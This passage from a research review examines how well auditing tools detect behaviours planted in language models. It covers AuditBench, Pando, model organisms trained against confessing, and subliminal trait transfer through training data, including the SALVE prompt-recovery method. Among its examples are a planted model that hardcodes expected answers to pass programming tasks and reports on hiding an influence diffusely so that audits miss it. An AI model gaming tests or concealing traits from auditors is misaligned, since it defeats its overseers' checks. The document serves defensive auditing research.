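The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, an auxiliary model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent. Without the auxiliary model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

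Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The five white-box tools together raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by almost 4 points.

The autoencoder did help in one case. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. The agent did better still with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming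 problems in that model, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave auditors an easier problem in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, from a description with ten fields such as colour and horsepower. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of the fields. The auditing agent sees ten descriptions with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and has to predict the model's answers to other descriptions. The table covers models that were not trained to explain their answers. The second column shows how well the fields in the agent's guessed rule match the real ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

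| Tool | Correct predictions | Match with the real fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 78.4 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 73.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2 |

Only the gradient-based methods helped. To see why, Zhong and colleagues measured what determines each tool's scores in 80 of the models. Whether a field was part of the rule explained an extra 55 percent of the variance in the RelP scores, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. It explained at most an extra 2 percent for the sparse-autoencoder scores, so features can show what a description contains without revealing which parts of it the model uses.

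All methods got worse as the rule used more fields. With RelP, accuracy fell from 96.6 percent for one field to 60.8 percent for four, and without a tool it fell from 94.4 to 57.2 percent. But RelP's advantage in identifying the fields grew from 6 points to 23. A rule with four fields also has up to 15 separate thresholds to work out, so spreading the influence more widely doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy.

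The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects these results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from an earlier project with three harmless quirks. Auditors could read a quirk from intermediate activations better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge through the training (rank correlation 0.76). The researchers also planted demographic biases in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and again found that success depended on how well the training had preserved the rest of the model. Some negative results for interpretability tools may therefore come from models damaged in training.

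Yet the tools also failed on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two audited models and for three different models as the agent. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural-language autoencoder's outputs described one as causing the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

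Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier to find because narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can look for anything out of place. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

### No audit test has planted a diffuse influence

None of these tests includes an influence that someone deliberately spread over many small contributions. *Pando* concentrates the influence in at most four fields per rule. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as a cause only if it alone changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. They also filter out behaviours that shift with trivial changes in wording, but a behaviour produced by many small influences might shift in the same way.

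No one has tested whether an interpretability audit would notice a diffuse influence. The behaviours in *AuditBench* could be diffuse inside the models, but nobody has measured how many features or neurons they depend on. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour "emerge[s] more diffusely".

The failures on concentrated influences are discouraging, but they don't establish whether an audit would notice a diffuse one. In several of them, the tool had detected something relevant, but the agent didn't know how to interpret it. With a diffuse influence, there would be the added problem of getting the tool to list it at all. To measure that problem separately, researchers would need pairs of models with the same behaviour, one with a few large internal contributors and one with thousands of small ones, and would have to confirm the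 difference by ablation.

### Training data whose influence no example shows

The evidence is much better for training data. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls instilled by a system prompt, writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers often comes to prefer owls too, although the data never mentions them. The original 2025 study found that language models couldn't infer the animal from reading the examples.

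Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain this with an approximate regularity in language models called log-linearity:

log Pr(response | prompt, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(prompt, response)

The vector φ(s) depends only on the system prompt s, and the vector ψ depends only on the example, meaning the user's prompt and the response. Both have roughly 10,000 dimensions. The trait corresponds to the direction v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where φ(∅) is the vector for an empty system prompt. An example is positively correlated with the trait if v · ψ is above zero, which means the trait would make its response slightly more likely.

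Training on n examples raises the sum of their log probabilities, which is approximately

φ(∅) · (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₙ)

If the vectors ψ stay roughly fixed, this sum can increase only if φ(∅) moves towards the total of the ψ vectors. When that total points partly along v, φ(∅) moves towards φ(s), and the model starts to behave as if it had the system prompt.

The individual correlations can be tiny. Suppose 10,000 examples have correlations with the trait that vary independently, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About 48 percent of the examples then point away from the trait, so inspecting any one of them is almost useless. But the correlations add up to 100 on average, with a standard deviation of only 20. This is the same effect as in the noisy thousand-feature example, with training examples in place of features.

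If the account is right, ordinary data should carry a trait in the same way as number sequences. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* confirms this with subsets of real preference data, in which each example pairs a better response with a worse one. Models trained on these subsets acquired particular preferences, answered in a language that never appeared in the data, or took on a different persona. In lecture notes with the same title, Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) add that the researchers had removed examples directly related to the trait and tested the models without a system prompt.

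The subsets also worked on models with different architectures, but Anthropic reports that in the original experiments with number sequences, students didn't reliably pick up the preference when their base model differed from the teacher's. Log-linearity predicts transfer between models only to the extent that they share ψ vectors, and Shetty and colleagues assume they do.

Even one bit per example can be enough to pass on a preference. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral model write number sequences, while a judge with a favourite animal decided only which sequences were better. Training on the judge's choices raised the model's preference for that animal, and training on the reversed choices lowered it. The effect was clear for cats and lions and weak for pandas.

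The researchers chose the preference data for its effect, but in an unselected dataset the small correlations with any given trait probably mostly cancel out. The influence may also be less evenly spread than the sum suggests, since one study of number sequences traced it to a small set of tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. But other researchers have since produced the effect without LoRA, by training only a model's embedding matrix, so it can't depend entirely on LoRA.

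### Recovering a prompt from a whole dataset

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) also provides the best evidence that an influence of this kind is detectable. Its method searches for the one system prompt that makes the whole dataset most likely, rather than inspecting examples.

In theory, the teacher's own prompt has the lowest expected loss. If the teacher generated its responses under the prompt s*, the expected loss of another prompt s equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the model's output distributions under s* and s. That divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Because the average includes every example, small differences across many examples add up.

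Nobody can search all possible prompts, so the SALVE method approximates the search. It replaces the system prompt's tokens with a "soft prompt" of 128 vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent to fit the data. These vectors don't correspond to words, so SALVE translates them into sentences by prompting the same model to repeat its system prompt.

The model sometimes answers with a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant, so SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time. It keeps four partial prompts, generates 16 possible next sentences for each, and tests all 64 candidates as system prompts on 256 training examples. It keeps the four with the lowest loss for the next round. After about 12 rounds, it returns the best prompt found.

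Hu and colleagues compared SALVE with eight other methods on number sequences generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of the prompt | Average loss | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own prompt | 0.410 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 |
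| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

LARGO also puts a soft prompt into words, but without the sentence-by-sentence search. Two other methods, and variants of GCG and GBDA, also scored 0 of 20. OPRO, in which a language model reads some of the examples and proposes prompts, produced sensible instructions about continuing number sequences, but these instructions fitted the data worse than no prompt.

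GBDA fitted the data almost as well as LARGO, but its prompts were gibberish and hardly changed which animal the model preferred. So besides pooling the data, the search has to stay within readable text, which the soft prompt seems to make possible. When Hu and colleagues replaced the sentence-by-sentence search with a simple choice among complete answers, SALVE still named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

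SALVE still worked when the data was mixed with unrelated numbers. Its success rate and the student's preference both rose with the share of biased examples, and it could identify the animal wherever the data still changed the student. It even worked on Llama-generated data that barely affected the student under standard training. Other ways of training on the same data did pass on the preference, so this result was not simply a false alarm, as an auditor might think.

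SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a vector added to its activations, so there was no original prompt to recover. In about a third of those runs, the search's candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but a more generic one was selected because it fitted better.

Hu and colleagues had a language model read each recovered prompt and make five guesses about the trait. The results varied between models for preference data selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. For sycophancy, one prompt led to a correct guess every time and another never did. Prompts from randomly chosen preference data almost never led to a correct guess, so false alarms were rare. Some prompts contained invented material, such as a digression about carbohydrates in one about flattering the user.

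Each of these datasets had a single planted trait. A real dataset may have many influences, and Hu and colleagues expect a single prompt to capture only the most prominent one. They suggest splitting the data into parts and finding a prompt for each.

### Detecting, locating and explaining

On one view of these results, an audit that inspects items one at a time would miss a diffuse influence, however careful the inspection. Shetty and colleagues conclude this about datasets and say that auditors must consider aggregate effects. The opposing view is that the influence still has to change what the model does, so behavioural tests and pooled methods will detect it even if nobody can say which parts are responsible.

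The second view is right that the number of parts doesn't matter to a behavioural test. Detecting an influence that doubles the rate of some response from 1 to 2 percent takes about 2,300 responses from each of the two models being compared, whether the influence comes from one feature or a million. But the auditor has to know which response to count. The agent in *AuditBench* failed almost two times out of three when it had only ordinary chat and no hint about what to look for.

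Pooled methods don't need that hint. SALVE needs only the dataset and a model. Wang and colleagues use another method to check planted behaviours. It averages the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and the original over 10,000 unrelated passages, then translates the average into words. Averaging mostly cancels differences specific to one passage and keeps any shift present in all of them. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier work with such differences found subliminal traits clearly visible in the student. But the method requires a version of the model without the influence, which may not exist if the influence dates from the model's original training.

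The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate three tasks. Detecting an influence means establishing that it exists, locating it means finding the parts that carry it, and explaining it means saying what it is. A method can explain an influence without locating it. SALVE can show that a dataset teaches a love of cats without identifying a single example that does so. The *AuditBench* agent, by contrast, had relevant features for the model that hardcodes answers but no explanation. In the hint experiment, resampling detected the hint's total effect, but the effect of each sentence was too small to measure.

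Locating a diffuse influence may also be less useful than it sounds. If 10,000 examples contribute equally to a trait, deleting the 100 that score highest leaves 99 percent of the influence in place. Someone who knows what the dataset teaches can instead decide not to use it. Knowing what the influence is also makes it easier to remove from a model, because an auditor can then collect the labelled examples needed to find and remove its direction.
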